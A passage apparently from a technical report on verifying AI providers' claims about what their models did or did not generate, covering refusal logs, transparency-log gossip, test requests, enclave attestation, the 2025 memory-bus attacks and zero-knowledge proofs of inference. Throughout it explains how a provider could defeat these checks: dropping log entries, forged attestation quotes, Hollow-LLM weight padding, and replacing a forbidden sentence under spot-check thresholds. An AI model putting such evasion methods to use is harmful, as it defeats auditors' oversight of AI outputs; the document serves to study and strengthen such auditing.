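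Hashing doesn't fully protect users either, because people with access to the records can still guess predictable prompts. According to Kamimura's notes, an early revision dropped a requirement for salting, which works like the nonce in *AEX*. Salting would have blocked such guesses, but it would also have stopped an investigator from looking up a known prompt. Version 04 instead suggests restricting access, limiting the rate of queries and keeping the records for a limited time.

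Nobody outside Kamimura's organization is known to have implemented the draft. The organization has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against version 04's definitions, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

### From "proof of non-generation" to records of refusals

The VeritasChain Standards Organization promised far more in its marketing. Around the time it submitted the draft, it introduced the underlying system as "Cryptographic Proof of Non-Generation" in the article *Proving What AI Didn't Generate*. There it told platforms they could respond to an accusation with "the cryptographic proof we never generated it in the first place".

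The argument was that each record contains the hash of the one before, so leaving a record out "requires breaking the hash chain". This is true when someone deletes a record from the middle of a published chain. But as Zhao's proof shows, a chain cannot show that a record is missing if the provider never wrote it. Because the provider holds the signing key, it could even delete an old record and rebuild everything after it, unless it had published a value from the original chain. The article lists publishing such a value as optional.

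*Proving What AI Didn't Generate* also describes how a regulator would use the records. The regulator takes a harmful prompt from a complaint, hashes it and searches for a refusal with the same hash. An extra space in the prompt would change the hash and make the search fail. The sample code also reports success as soon as it finds one matching refusal, without checking whether the same prompt ever produced an output. If a user had sent the prompt five times and got an image on the last try, the code would still report a refusal to the regulator.

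Kamimura soon narrowed the claims of *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026). The revision notes record a change of name from "Negative Proof" to "Verifiable Refusal Record". By January 29, 2026, version 01 already said that the draft offered no "cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred". Version 04 withdrew the statement that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging, and instead describes which omissions an auditor could detect. A developer that cites the draft to show that its model never produced something is therefore claiming more than Kamimura does.

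*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual draft, describes how to record refusals during tests instead of refusals of users. The operator of a system that governs AI agents runs a published set of attacks against it and signs a report. For each attack, the report contains the refusal message and a log of the whole attempt. The forbidden action must not appear in that log. Details of each run depend on a random number included in the report, so the operator can't present an old log as a new run.

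However, the operator runs and signs its own tests, so it could discard a run in which an attack succeeded and publish the next one. The report also does not prove that the operator tested the same version that its customers use. Sabey acknowledges these limits and adds that a report does not cover attacks that it leaves out or the time between runs. Such reports could support a narrow claim about how a system responds to certain attacks, but they are not evidence of what it produced for its users.

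### Receipts, several logs and comparing heads

Zhao proposes to address omissions with evidence that the provider does not control, some of which can come from users. If the provider signed a receipt for every answer, a user could later ask for an inclusion proof showing that the answer is in the log. If the entry were missing, the receipt with the provider's signature would be evidence of the omission.

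Let's Encrypt (2025) explains that the traditional receipt in Certificate Transparency is only a promise to add the certificate, conventionally within 24 hours. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures since 2016, including six in which a log issued a receipt and never added the certificate. The usual cause was software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them and then lost track of some. Ayer recommends issuing no receipt until the log has signed and stored a head that includes the entry. SCITT similarly requires a service to register a statement before releasing the receipt.

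For AI outputs, the receipt would have to cover both the request and the answer. Otherwise, a provider could acknowledge the request and then record a false refusal. Version 01 of the refusal draft added a "Refusal Receipt" for users, according to Kamimura's notes. But a receipt for a refused request would prove something the provider is already willing to prove. The most important receipts would belong to users who received a forbidden image, and those users have good reason to keep quiet. The person in the image has reason to complain but has no receipt, because someone else made the request.

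The refusal draft offers no protection if the provider and its transparency service collude, for example by agreeing to remove an entry before anyone has seen the log head. Registering each record with two or three independent services makes such collusion harder. Certificate Transparency uses the same defense, and Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* has new log operators assert that they are independent of the existing ones. However, a record that the provider never submits will still be missing from every log.

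A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of one log, showing a user a version that includes her entry and the auditor one that omits it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. The user and the auditor can detect the fraud by comparing signed log heads, because two heads for the same number of entries should have the same root. Engineers call this comparison gossip. Ayer counts four cases of inconsistent heads, at least some of them accidents. In one, an operator had reused a real log's key for a test log. An AI provider could publish its log heads widely without exposing any chats, because a head contains little more than a hash, a count and a signature.

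### Test requests

Outsiders can also create events themselves and check whether the log records them. Google does this with certificate logs. It asks log operators to accept test certificates from its monitoring system, which checks in near real time whether logs include the certificates they should (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Outside checks of this kind do find faults. In July 2025, Google's Chrome team found data missing from a new log run by the internet company Cloudflare, which then withdrew its application for that log and its sister logs (Valenta 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

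To test an AI provider, an outsider would send requests through ordinary accounts, save the answers and later demand an inclusion proof for each. If the provider drops a fraction *q* of all events at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test requests is missing from the log is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every test appears in the log is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester catches the provider with about 95% probability. This is the rule of three again, with the number of tests needed equal to about 3/*q*:

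| Share of events dropped | Dropped per billion events | Tests for a 95% chance of catching it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

The number of test requests needed to detect missing log entries doesn't depend on the size of the log. A few hundred would expose badly broken logging, even at a provider that handles billions of events. But detecting a provider that drops one event in a million, or a thousand in every billion, would take about three million requests.

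In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same mathematics to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. They also find that spot checks fail when very little is missing. To address this, they have the customer add redundant data before handing over the file, so that small losses can be repaired and only losses large enough to detect do damage. This wouldn't work for an AI provider's log, because the provider creates the events itself and no outsider has a full copy to protect.

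The table also assumes that the provider drops events at random, but even accidental failures tend to come in bursts. In April 2026 a certificate authority called Certainly issued certificates at up to 360 a second to test its capacity, which overloaded its logging software. Some or all of the audit-log entries were missing for 5,868 certificates, all from two days, according to *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (djeffery, 2026). Certainly discovered this only during its annual audit. A tester who sends one request a day would have had two chances to notice such a fault, so it makes sense to send extra requests when a service is busiest.

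A provider that wants to hide something would choose which records to omit, rather than omitting them at random. It could log every request for a birthday card and leave out the illegal images, and test requests for birthday cards would all pass. Testers would have to request the kind of output the provider wants to hide, and sometimes get it. They would also have to look like ordinary users. Google's test certificates come from a root certificate that log operators know about. This is good enough for finding faults, but a dishonest operator could recognize the test certificates and give them special treatment.

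Well-disguised tests can also expose false records, because a tester who received an image can check whether the log records DENY for that request. But each test checks only the tester's own request. If a provider drops only someone else's event, every test will pass, no matter how many are run.

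## Attested inference in hardware enclaves

Even with test requests, the provider still controls the program that writes the log. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), could take away some of that control. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its memory or alter the program inside. On current servers, an enclave is often a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with other virtual machines.

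The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement that identifies the code an enclave is running. If that code logs every output and the model can't run anywhere else, the log is complete, and a search of it can support a history claim. Ensuring that the model can't run anywhere else is much harder than logging every output.

### How remote attestation works

Say an image service wants to convince a distant auditor that its model runs inside a program that logs every image. The process, as Gloria Z (2026) describes it in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, begins when the machine powers on. Software loads in stages, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. Before each stage runs, the machine hashes it and mixes the hash into a protected register:

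new value = H(old value, H(next stage))

The final value, called the measurement, depends on all the stages and their order. If the service changes one line of the logging program, the measurement changes, and software that loads later can't set the register back to the expected value.

The chip also holds a secret key that its manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, put there at the factory. This key certifies an attestation key, and a chain of certificates links the attestation key to the manufacturer. Without the chain, the auditor couldn't tell whose key had signed the measurement.

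The auditor sends a nonce, and the chip returns a quote containing the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version, signed with the attestation key. The fresh nonce stops the service from reusing an old quote. The auditor checks the signature and the certificates, rejects firmware with known flaws, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

The auditor can work out the expected measurement by compiling the service's published source code and hashing the result. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives everyone exactly the same file. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends such builds because whoever compiles the program could otherwise add code unnoticed. But they are not yet the norm. According to Gloria Z, companies commonly have an outside build service certify which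 source code it compiled, so the auditor has to trust the build service too.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which sit outside the main processor and need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 has its own key and measures its own firmware. The enclave on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation, opens an encrypted link to the GPU, and can send the auditor its own attestation together with the GPU's. The largest models need many GPUs, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the links between them.

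### What a quote does and does not prove

A valid quote proves roughly that a chip certified by Intel answered the auditor's nonce and reported an enclave that started with software whose hash is M. The auditor still has to find out what that software does. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* argues that companies sharing a system don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code, and can agree on measured builds and logging rules, with source review for more sensitive uses. That may be enough for a bank that wants to keep its data from a cloud operator, but not when the developer under suspicion wrote the program. If nobody outside has read the code, a matching hash proves only that the same unknown program is running. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the model provider among the threats its technology does not protect against.

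The measurement may also omit some settings. If an operator can switch off logging with a start-up option, and the measurement covers the program but not its options, the quote will be identical with logging on or off. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave system, heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Similarly, the quote doesn't show which model the program loaded unless the program hashes the weights and adds the result to its report.

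The measurement describes the software only as it was at launch, so someone who later exploits a bug in the operating system could change the program without changing the quote. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out whatever the enclave doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

Even a perfect quote covers only one enclave. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, running the same model without logging, and neither machine could detect the other. An auditor can't request a quote from a machine that nobody has disclosed, and finding it would require accounting for the data center's computing capacity.

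### Locking the model to the logging program

The developer could instead make undisclosed machines useless by encrypting the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which a key-release service sends the model's decryption key only after the hardware and software pass attestation. In the more detailed exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its quote. The key service checks the quote and then encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can decrypt it. A second machine without the logging program would have the wrong measurement and get no key.

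Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their design to keep users' data private and to stop thieves from stealing weights. To support a history claim, the approved program must also log. Gloria Z suggests that it record metadata for each run and add a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals. That leaves a gap, because the operator could cut the power after the program releases an output but before it writes the next summary. A stricter program would do the following for each request:

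1. Send a record of the request to an independent log and wait for a signed inclusion proof.
2. Generate the output, encrypt it, send it to the log and wait for another proof.
3. Release the output to the user.

The operator controls the network and could block the log entry, but then the program would never release the output. If the operator cuts the power during a run, the log contains a request with no outcome. The auditor would know that the run ended early and that nobody received its output through the enclave, but not what the model had generated.

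As long as the weights stay locked to the enclave, the provider can't omit from the log any output that someone received, so Zhao's proof that a clean log is not enough doesn't apply. If a search of the log with a sound matching rule found no match, that would support the claim that this model never delivered the forbidden output.

Some smaller services already offer part of this. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes an enclave that signs each response, along with the time and a hash of the request, so that a customer can prove where an output came from. But the signed data contains no running count, so a customer with the tenth response and an auditor with the twelfth couldn't tell from the signatures whether there was an eleventh.

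### What else must hold

The weights must not exist in usable form anywhere outside the enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that developers usually finish training before they encrypt the weights, which leaves an unencrypted copy. They suggest destroying that copy or training the model inside an enclave from the start. A developer can't prove that it destroyed every copy of a file, because it could have made another one first. Backups, copies on researchers' machines and copies licensed to other hosts raise the same problem. Training inside an enclave would give an auditor something to check, but their paper doesn't explain how to do it, and it is too late for a model that already exists.

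The key that decrypts the weights needs equal care. Many companies would keep it in a cloud provider's key management service, where an administrator can change the rules for releasing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over the model owner's administrator account could decrypt the weights after "a simple policy edit". If the model owner is the party under suspicion, it already has that account. A safer arrangement is a key service that runs in an enclave, generates the key there and never lets it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is difficult with some current enclaves, partly because they have no permanent storage.

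Updates to the logging program can also let outputs go unrecorded. Each new version has a new measurement, which somebody has to add to the approved list. If the list included a version that didn't log, even for one afternoon, the developer could have run the model unrecorded that afternoon, and today's quotes would still be valid. The auditor therefore needs the full history of approved versions, which the developer could publish in a tamper-evident log.

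A provider might also try a rollback, restarting an enclave from an older copy of its log so that the latest entries disappear. The program can't detect this from its own files, because the older copy is internally consistent. It has to obtain the newest log head from someone outside and refuse to start if its own copy is behind. Replaying old contents of working memory can be a problem too. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers dropped the protection against this when they moved enclaves from personal computers to servers.

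Finally, the log must be searchable. Hashes alone would not reveal a near-copy, but the enclave could encrypt each full output so that only a second attested program can decrypt it. That program would run a matching rule and report only the number of matches. In a dispute like the one over ChatGPT's logs, the publishers could then have every chat searched without reading any of them, and a novelist who came forward two years later could have a new search run.

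### Systems in use in late 2026

The large companies have built much of the machinery for attestation, but mostly to assure users that nobody is keeping or reading their data.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The first requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that the system must not retain personal data after responding, "including via logging or for debugging". Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and says its devices will trust only software it has approved. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system and, for the most sensitive components, bases attestation on at least two independent vendors. The post adds that these protections would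 phase in over a summer preview. Apple (2026) also published a report, with an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, on its controls over setting up these servers between May 2025 and April 2026.

Google's version runs its Gemini models on its AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes attestation and encryption meant to keep out everyone but the user, including Google. The system uses an AMD-based enclave to isolate memory, as The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported. Google claims in a technical brief that the TPUs have properties "comparable to a typical TEE" and that nobody can get administrative access to the programs running on them. Google designs those chips, runs the servers and trains the models. If Google made a non-generation claim, an auditor relying on attestation from the TPUs would have to take Google's word about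 its own hardware.

Meta published the design of its enclave system in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025). In May 2026 it used the system to launch Incognito Chat, which lets users talk to its assistant without keeping a record on Meta's servers, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. "Your conversations are not saved," Meta told users in a post quoted in Reuters's *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

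On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The product processes their requests in attested hardware that OpenAI can't see into, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). It is still in alpha and has no published price.

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a design, not a running service. Anthropic at first required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and automated monitoring sends its warnings straight to the customer, according to the Chinese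 technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Under this program, Anthropic does not hold the records, whether or not an enclave is involved.

### Private services leave the provider nothing to search

A provider can't search model outputs that it can't see. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts it as an advantage that a provider can't read users' queries or be forced by subpoena to hand them over. But this also removes the main source of evidence for someone who suspects that a model copied their book. If ChatGPT had worked like Incognito Chat, OpenAI would have had no output logs to preserve under Judge Wang's order. Meta can offer good evidence that it has no records of Incognito Chat conversations, but without records it can't make a record claim about what its model wrote in them.

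OpenAI is trying to keep some oversight without reading its customers' data. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support this kind of safeguard.

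*Your data*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes two versions of this arrangement, and neither would give OpenAI a complete set of outputs to search. In the first, content stays in storage that the customer controls, so an investigator would have to approach customers one by one. In the second, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it, but the guide says that for one of the covered services, OpenAI may retain only flagged content and a sample of requests.

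OpenAI keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for human review, even for customers with zero data retention. The guide describes a scan of images and files that customers submit. Such a scan can reveal that a customer sent an illegal photograph, but it can't support a claim about images the model generated from text.

A provider that keeps no records can still make a limited negative claim if the attested program checks each output before releasing it. Suppose the program runs a published image classifier and blocks any image the classifier flags. If the weights are locked to that program, an auditor can conclude that no image the classifier would flag ever reached a user, without anyone storing or viewing an image. But as with searching chats before they expire, nobody can later apply a better rule to past outputs.

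### The memory attacks of 2025

All of this relies on the hardware accurately reporting what it runs. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server connects a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two worked on an older generation of Intel servers. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported that TEE.fail extended the method to newer machines and also affected AMD's enclaves.

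Chuang and colleagues built such equipment for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts, where an earlier estimate had put the cost at around $170,000. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and could then sign quotes for enclaves that did not exist. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected programs, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. The attack therefore broke the secrecy of the enclave's memory and, worse for an auditor, meant that a valid quote no longer proved which code was running.

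Intel and AMD both responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company therefore plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

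The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's guards. It is much less reassuring when the company making the non-generation claim owns the data center. With one extracted key, that company could forge a quote for the logging program, receive the key to the weights and run the model without recording its outputs, while every other machine kept producing genuine quotes.

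The attack is harder if the developer runs its model in another company's data center. For example, Apple would need Google's help to tamper with a server in Google's data center, and Apple's ledger of approved hardware should make it difficult to add an unapproved machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now verify where a chip is located, or accept only listed chips in secure places. These measures help against outsiders who physically tamper with the hardware, but they do not protect the auditor if the developer and the data center's owner cooperate.

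Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Side-channel attacks, such as Spectre and Foreshadow, reveal secrets through the way a processor behaves. Manufacturers have patched many of them, but a patch doesn't restore confidence in earlier quotes. If researchers publish a flaw in June, the quotes from March become weaker evidence, because an auditor has to consider whether the provider already knew about it then. Gloria Z points out another risk, that anyone able to certify attestation keys on a manufacturer's behalf could produce valid quotes without owning a chip.

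In a test widely reported in November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. He finds this troubling because enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. The disconnection does not prove that an enclave failed, since a prompt can leak elsewhere on its way to the model.

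### What it costs

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, tested private chat on an H100 in confidential mode and found that the enclave added negligible delay for large models. The test used a single GPU, but developers of the largest models would need the same protection across many. According to Gloria Z, research on using enclaves to verify what a data center has run has so far relied on small models running inside the main processor.

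Logging every output would also take storage and time. If a typical text answer takes up 4 kilobytes, a billion answers a day come to 4 terabytes, which a large provider could store easily. A billion images of one megabyte each would need a petabyte a day, 250 times as much. Each answer would also have to wait for the log's proof. A one-second wait matters little for an image, but chat services show text as the model writes it, so a program that logs before it releases anything would have to hold back the whole answer or get a separate proof for every few words.

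## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check it with ordinary software, even years later, and unlike an attestation, it does not depend on the trustworthiness of a chip. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so a developer can prove where an output came from while keeping the model's weights secret.

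### The statement and its proof

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The developer publishes the model's architecture *A*, which is the layout of its layers, and a commitment *C* to the secret weights. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, it then proves this statement:

There are weights *W* that match *C*, and running *A* with *W* on *x* gives *y*.

If the model samples at random, the statement must also include the seed. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the statement as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *r* is a seed that the server did not choose.

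To build the proof, the developer first commits to the weights, often with a Merkle tree like the ones in tamper-evident logs. It then translates the network into equations. Most of a language model's work is multiplication and addition. For a neuron with weights 2, −3 and 1 and inputs 4, 1 and 5, one equation requires the sum to be 2×4 − 3×1 + 1×5 = 10. A single pass through GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications, according to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). Other steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, have no simple equation. Wang's proof system, also called NanoZK, replaces each of these functions with a table of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that every result comes from the table.

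The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. In Sable, Solberg's system, the prime is about 2.1 billion. A sum that is off by exactly this prime would still satisfy its equation, so Solberg adds limits that keep every value too small to wrap.

Next the developer runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values. Checking every equation would take about as long as running the model, but random tests are much faster. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, *K* and *L*, gives *M*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *v* and compares *K*(*Lv*) with *Mv*, which takes far less work than multiplying *K* by *L*. If even one entry of *M* is wrong, the chance that the two results match is at most 1 divided by the prime. Real systems apply similar tests to whole layers and draw the random numbers from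 a much larger range.

If a developer could predict the tests, it could prepare false values that pass them. It therefore has to derive the tests by hashing its own commitments, so that changing any committed value also changes the tests. Deriving the tests this way lets the developer put the whole proof in one file. To check the proof, an auditor needs that file, the commitment to the weights, the input and the output, but not the weights.

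### What stays hidden

NanoZK hides the weights and intermediate values from the auditor, and it can also hide the user's prompt. The provider still sees the prompt, as in any ordinary service. The architecture is usually public, but *FlashProve-Next* hides it too, along with the provider's instructions to the model and the model's reasoning.

If rounding errors sometimes stop an honest provider from producing a proof, those failures can also leak information, because they depend on hidden values inside the model. *FlashProve-Next* calculates that with a failure rate of about one in a million, someone who sent a million requests could start to learn about those values.

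Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public.

### Most systems prove a stand-in

Commercial services run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. The result can depend on the order of the additions and on how many other requests the machine is handling. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so most proof systems use an integer version of the model.

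The integer version often ranks a different token first than the original does. Solberg found that this happened at 13.7% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports about 15% for its own stand-in. The rate is lower for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Solberg reports 6.8% in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

These differences add up because every token depends on the ones before it. If the two versions agree on each token with probability 0.863, and the disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 50 tokens with probability 0.863⁵⁰, or about 0.06%. A developer therefore can't expect to use the integer version to prove a reply that its ordinary service gave last year. Proving that the integer version gives a harmless reply to the same prompt also shows little about what the user received.

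The developer could avoid this by serving the integer version from the start. Customers may accept that, since Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But it can't help with replies the developer has already sent.

### What proofs cost

In 2024, ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of GPT-2. The same year, zkLLM proved a run of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes on one A100, a data-center GPU. In 2025, zkGPT cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) used recursive proofs, which replace a long proof with a shorter proof that the long one passes verification. ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek adapted for such proofs, is based on this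 work.

Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments, so several machines can work at once. But Wang measured complete layers only in models much narrower than GPT-2. For GPT-2, Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or two minutes on 12.

FlashProve made the largest jump in model size. It proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *FlashProve-Next* reports that FlashProve's proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, the step in which the model reads a prompt before it starts to answer. By default, each proof of a 1,024-token stretch of text covers only one new token, although an optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Solberg reports that each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million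 proofs at 24 proofs a batch, before the provider has to publish a new one.

Two more systems followed in November 2026. Sable proves an entire reply. *FlashProve-Next*, which is by an independent researcher despite its name, proves the floating-point model that customers use, but only by spot checks.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
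| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 128 virtual CPUs | 1 hour | – | Stand-in |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 | 13 minutes | – | Stand-in |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU, 32 threads | 22 seconds | – | Stand-in |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | One GPU (projected) | 14 minutes | 6 minutes, or 30 seconds on 12 threads | Stand-in |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | – | Stand-in |
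| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Stand-in |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One RTX 6000D | 7.5 minutes | 11 seconds | Served model, by spot checks |

(The papers that compare these systems give no checking times for ZKML, zkLLM, zkGPT or FlashProve.)

*FlashProve-Next* has also proved replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only a few spot checks. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it has proved only one component, using public weights.

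Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A provider with a billion such requests a day would pay $64 million a day to prove them all, and *FlashProve-Next* suggests proving about 1% of replies. A developer answering an accusation would pay much less because it has to prove only the disputed replies. If it served an exact model and kept the prompts and seeds, it could prove them for a few cents each.

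Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* commits to the values between all 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but proves only five of the blocks, which takes 21 minutes. It does not claim that proving so few blocks can authenticate a whole run. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut proving time to milliseconds by checking random paths through the network. Their method can detect a substantially different model, but it doesn't prove that the output is exactly right, and it reveals some of the weights. Non-cryptographic checks such as TOPLOC and DiFR also need little computation, but the checker must have the weights.

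The company Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company's early results also use integer arithmetic and are limited to 16,000 tokens.

### Just under half the tokens can be wrong

*FlashProve-Next* can prove inference by floating-point models because it allows each step a small rounding error. It checks a random selection of steps. It separately checks whether a random selection of tokens follows the sampling rule, which determines how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At the default settings, the design doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice if the provider breaks that rule for just under half the tokens in every reply.

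Like test requests to a log, spot checks catch common faults but easily miss rare ones. If half the tokens break the rule, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, negligible even if the provider retries many times. If 1% break it, the chance is 35%, and a provider that can retry will soon pass.

The default makes sense for catching a provider that wants to save money, because secretly switching to a cheaper model affects nearly every step. But a developer can hide one sentence by changing very little. If a 500-token reply contained a forbidden sentence of 20 tokens, the developer could replace it with a harmless one, let the model continue from there, log the new reply and prove that instead. Only 4% of the tokens would break the rule. The strictest setting that *FlashProve-Next* estimates, a 10% threshold that takes about 6.6 times as much work as the default, would not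 reliably catch this. By the paper's formula, a 4% threshold would take 1,783 token checks, more than three for every token in the reply, so it would be simpler to check every token.

Hidden reasoning makes the problem worse, because the threshold applies to all generated tokens together. In one of the paper's tests, the model wrote 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a visible answer of ten tokens. The answer was 8% of the total, so the provider could have replaced all of it and stayed within even the 10% limit.

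The paper explicitly excludes small changes to the output from its protections. A proof from this system is good evidence that a reply came mostly from the committed model, but it can't rule out that the model wrote one denied sentence.

### What a commitment to weights leaves open

Gong and colleagues' attack, published in July 2026, works even when a proof covers every step exactly. In the attack, a dishonest provider advertises a 12-layer model but has only a six-layer one, so it adds six layers whose weights are all zero. Each layer in such a model adds its result to its input, so the zero layers change nothing and the padded model gives exactly the same outputs as the small one. The provider commits to the padded weights, answers users with the small model and uses the padded one to generate a proof when an auditor asks.

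A second trick widens the layers by filling them with copies. With both tricks, a small model passed for one that would have taken 2.4 to 3.1 times as long to run. Its proofs were the same size as those of a real large model and took about as long to make.

In this attack, called Hollow-LLM, the proof is valid because the padded weights do give that output. The commitment ties the output to one fixed set of secret weights, but it doesn't guarantee that those weights are the model the provider advertised, or that anyone did the computation a model of that size would normally need.

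A denial depends on which model the developer means, but rarely on that model's size. If a company denies that its flagship model wrote a passage and proves what the model behind commitment *C* wrote, someone still has to show that *C* is a commitment to the flagship.

Gong and colleagues consider several remedies. A provider could prove that its weights are not all zero, but this would take a lot of computation, and an attacker might find other padding that passes. Auditors could set unexpected hard questions or test the model with parts switched off, which makes cheating riskier but not impossible. The provider could also run the model in an enclave, but this again requires trusting the hardware. The problem is easier for open-weight models, since anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the published file and compare. A regulator with access to a closed model could do the same on the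 developer's premises, but would need other evidence that customers used this model.

### "This request gave this output and not that one"

An exact proof with a fixed seed supports one kind of negative claim. The same weights, input and seed can give only one output, so a developer who proves that a request produced a weather report also proves that the run did not produce a newspaper article. This could expose a forged screenshot if the accuser identifies the request.

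The proof has to cover the whole reply. Sable checks every token and the rule for stopping. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply. A developer could therefore cut off a reply just before the offending paragraph and still have a valid proof.

The developer also must not control the seed. If a prompt yields a forbidden text only some of the time, a developer that can pick new seeds can keep trying until it gets a harmless reply, then prove that one. Sable derives the seed from a random number that the customer supplies. The customer has to keep that number, and preferably a signed receipt for the request, or nobody will be able to tell later which seed was correct. Similarly, if the statement omits the provider's hidden instructions, the developer can change them until the model gives a different answer.

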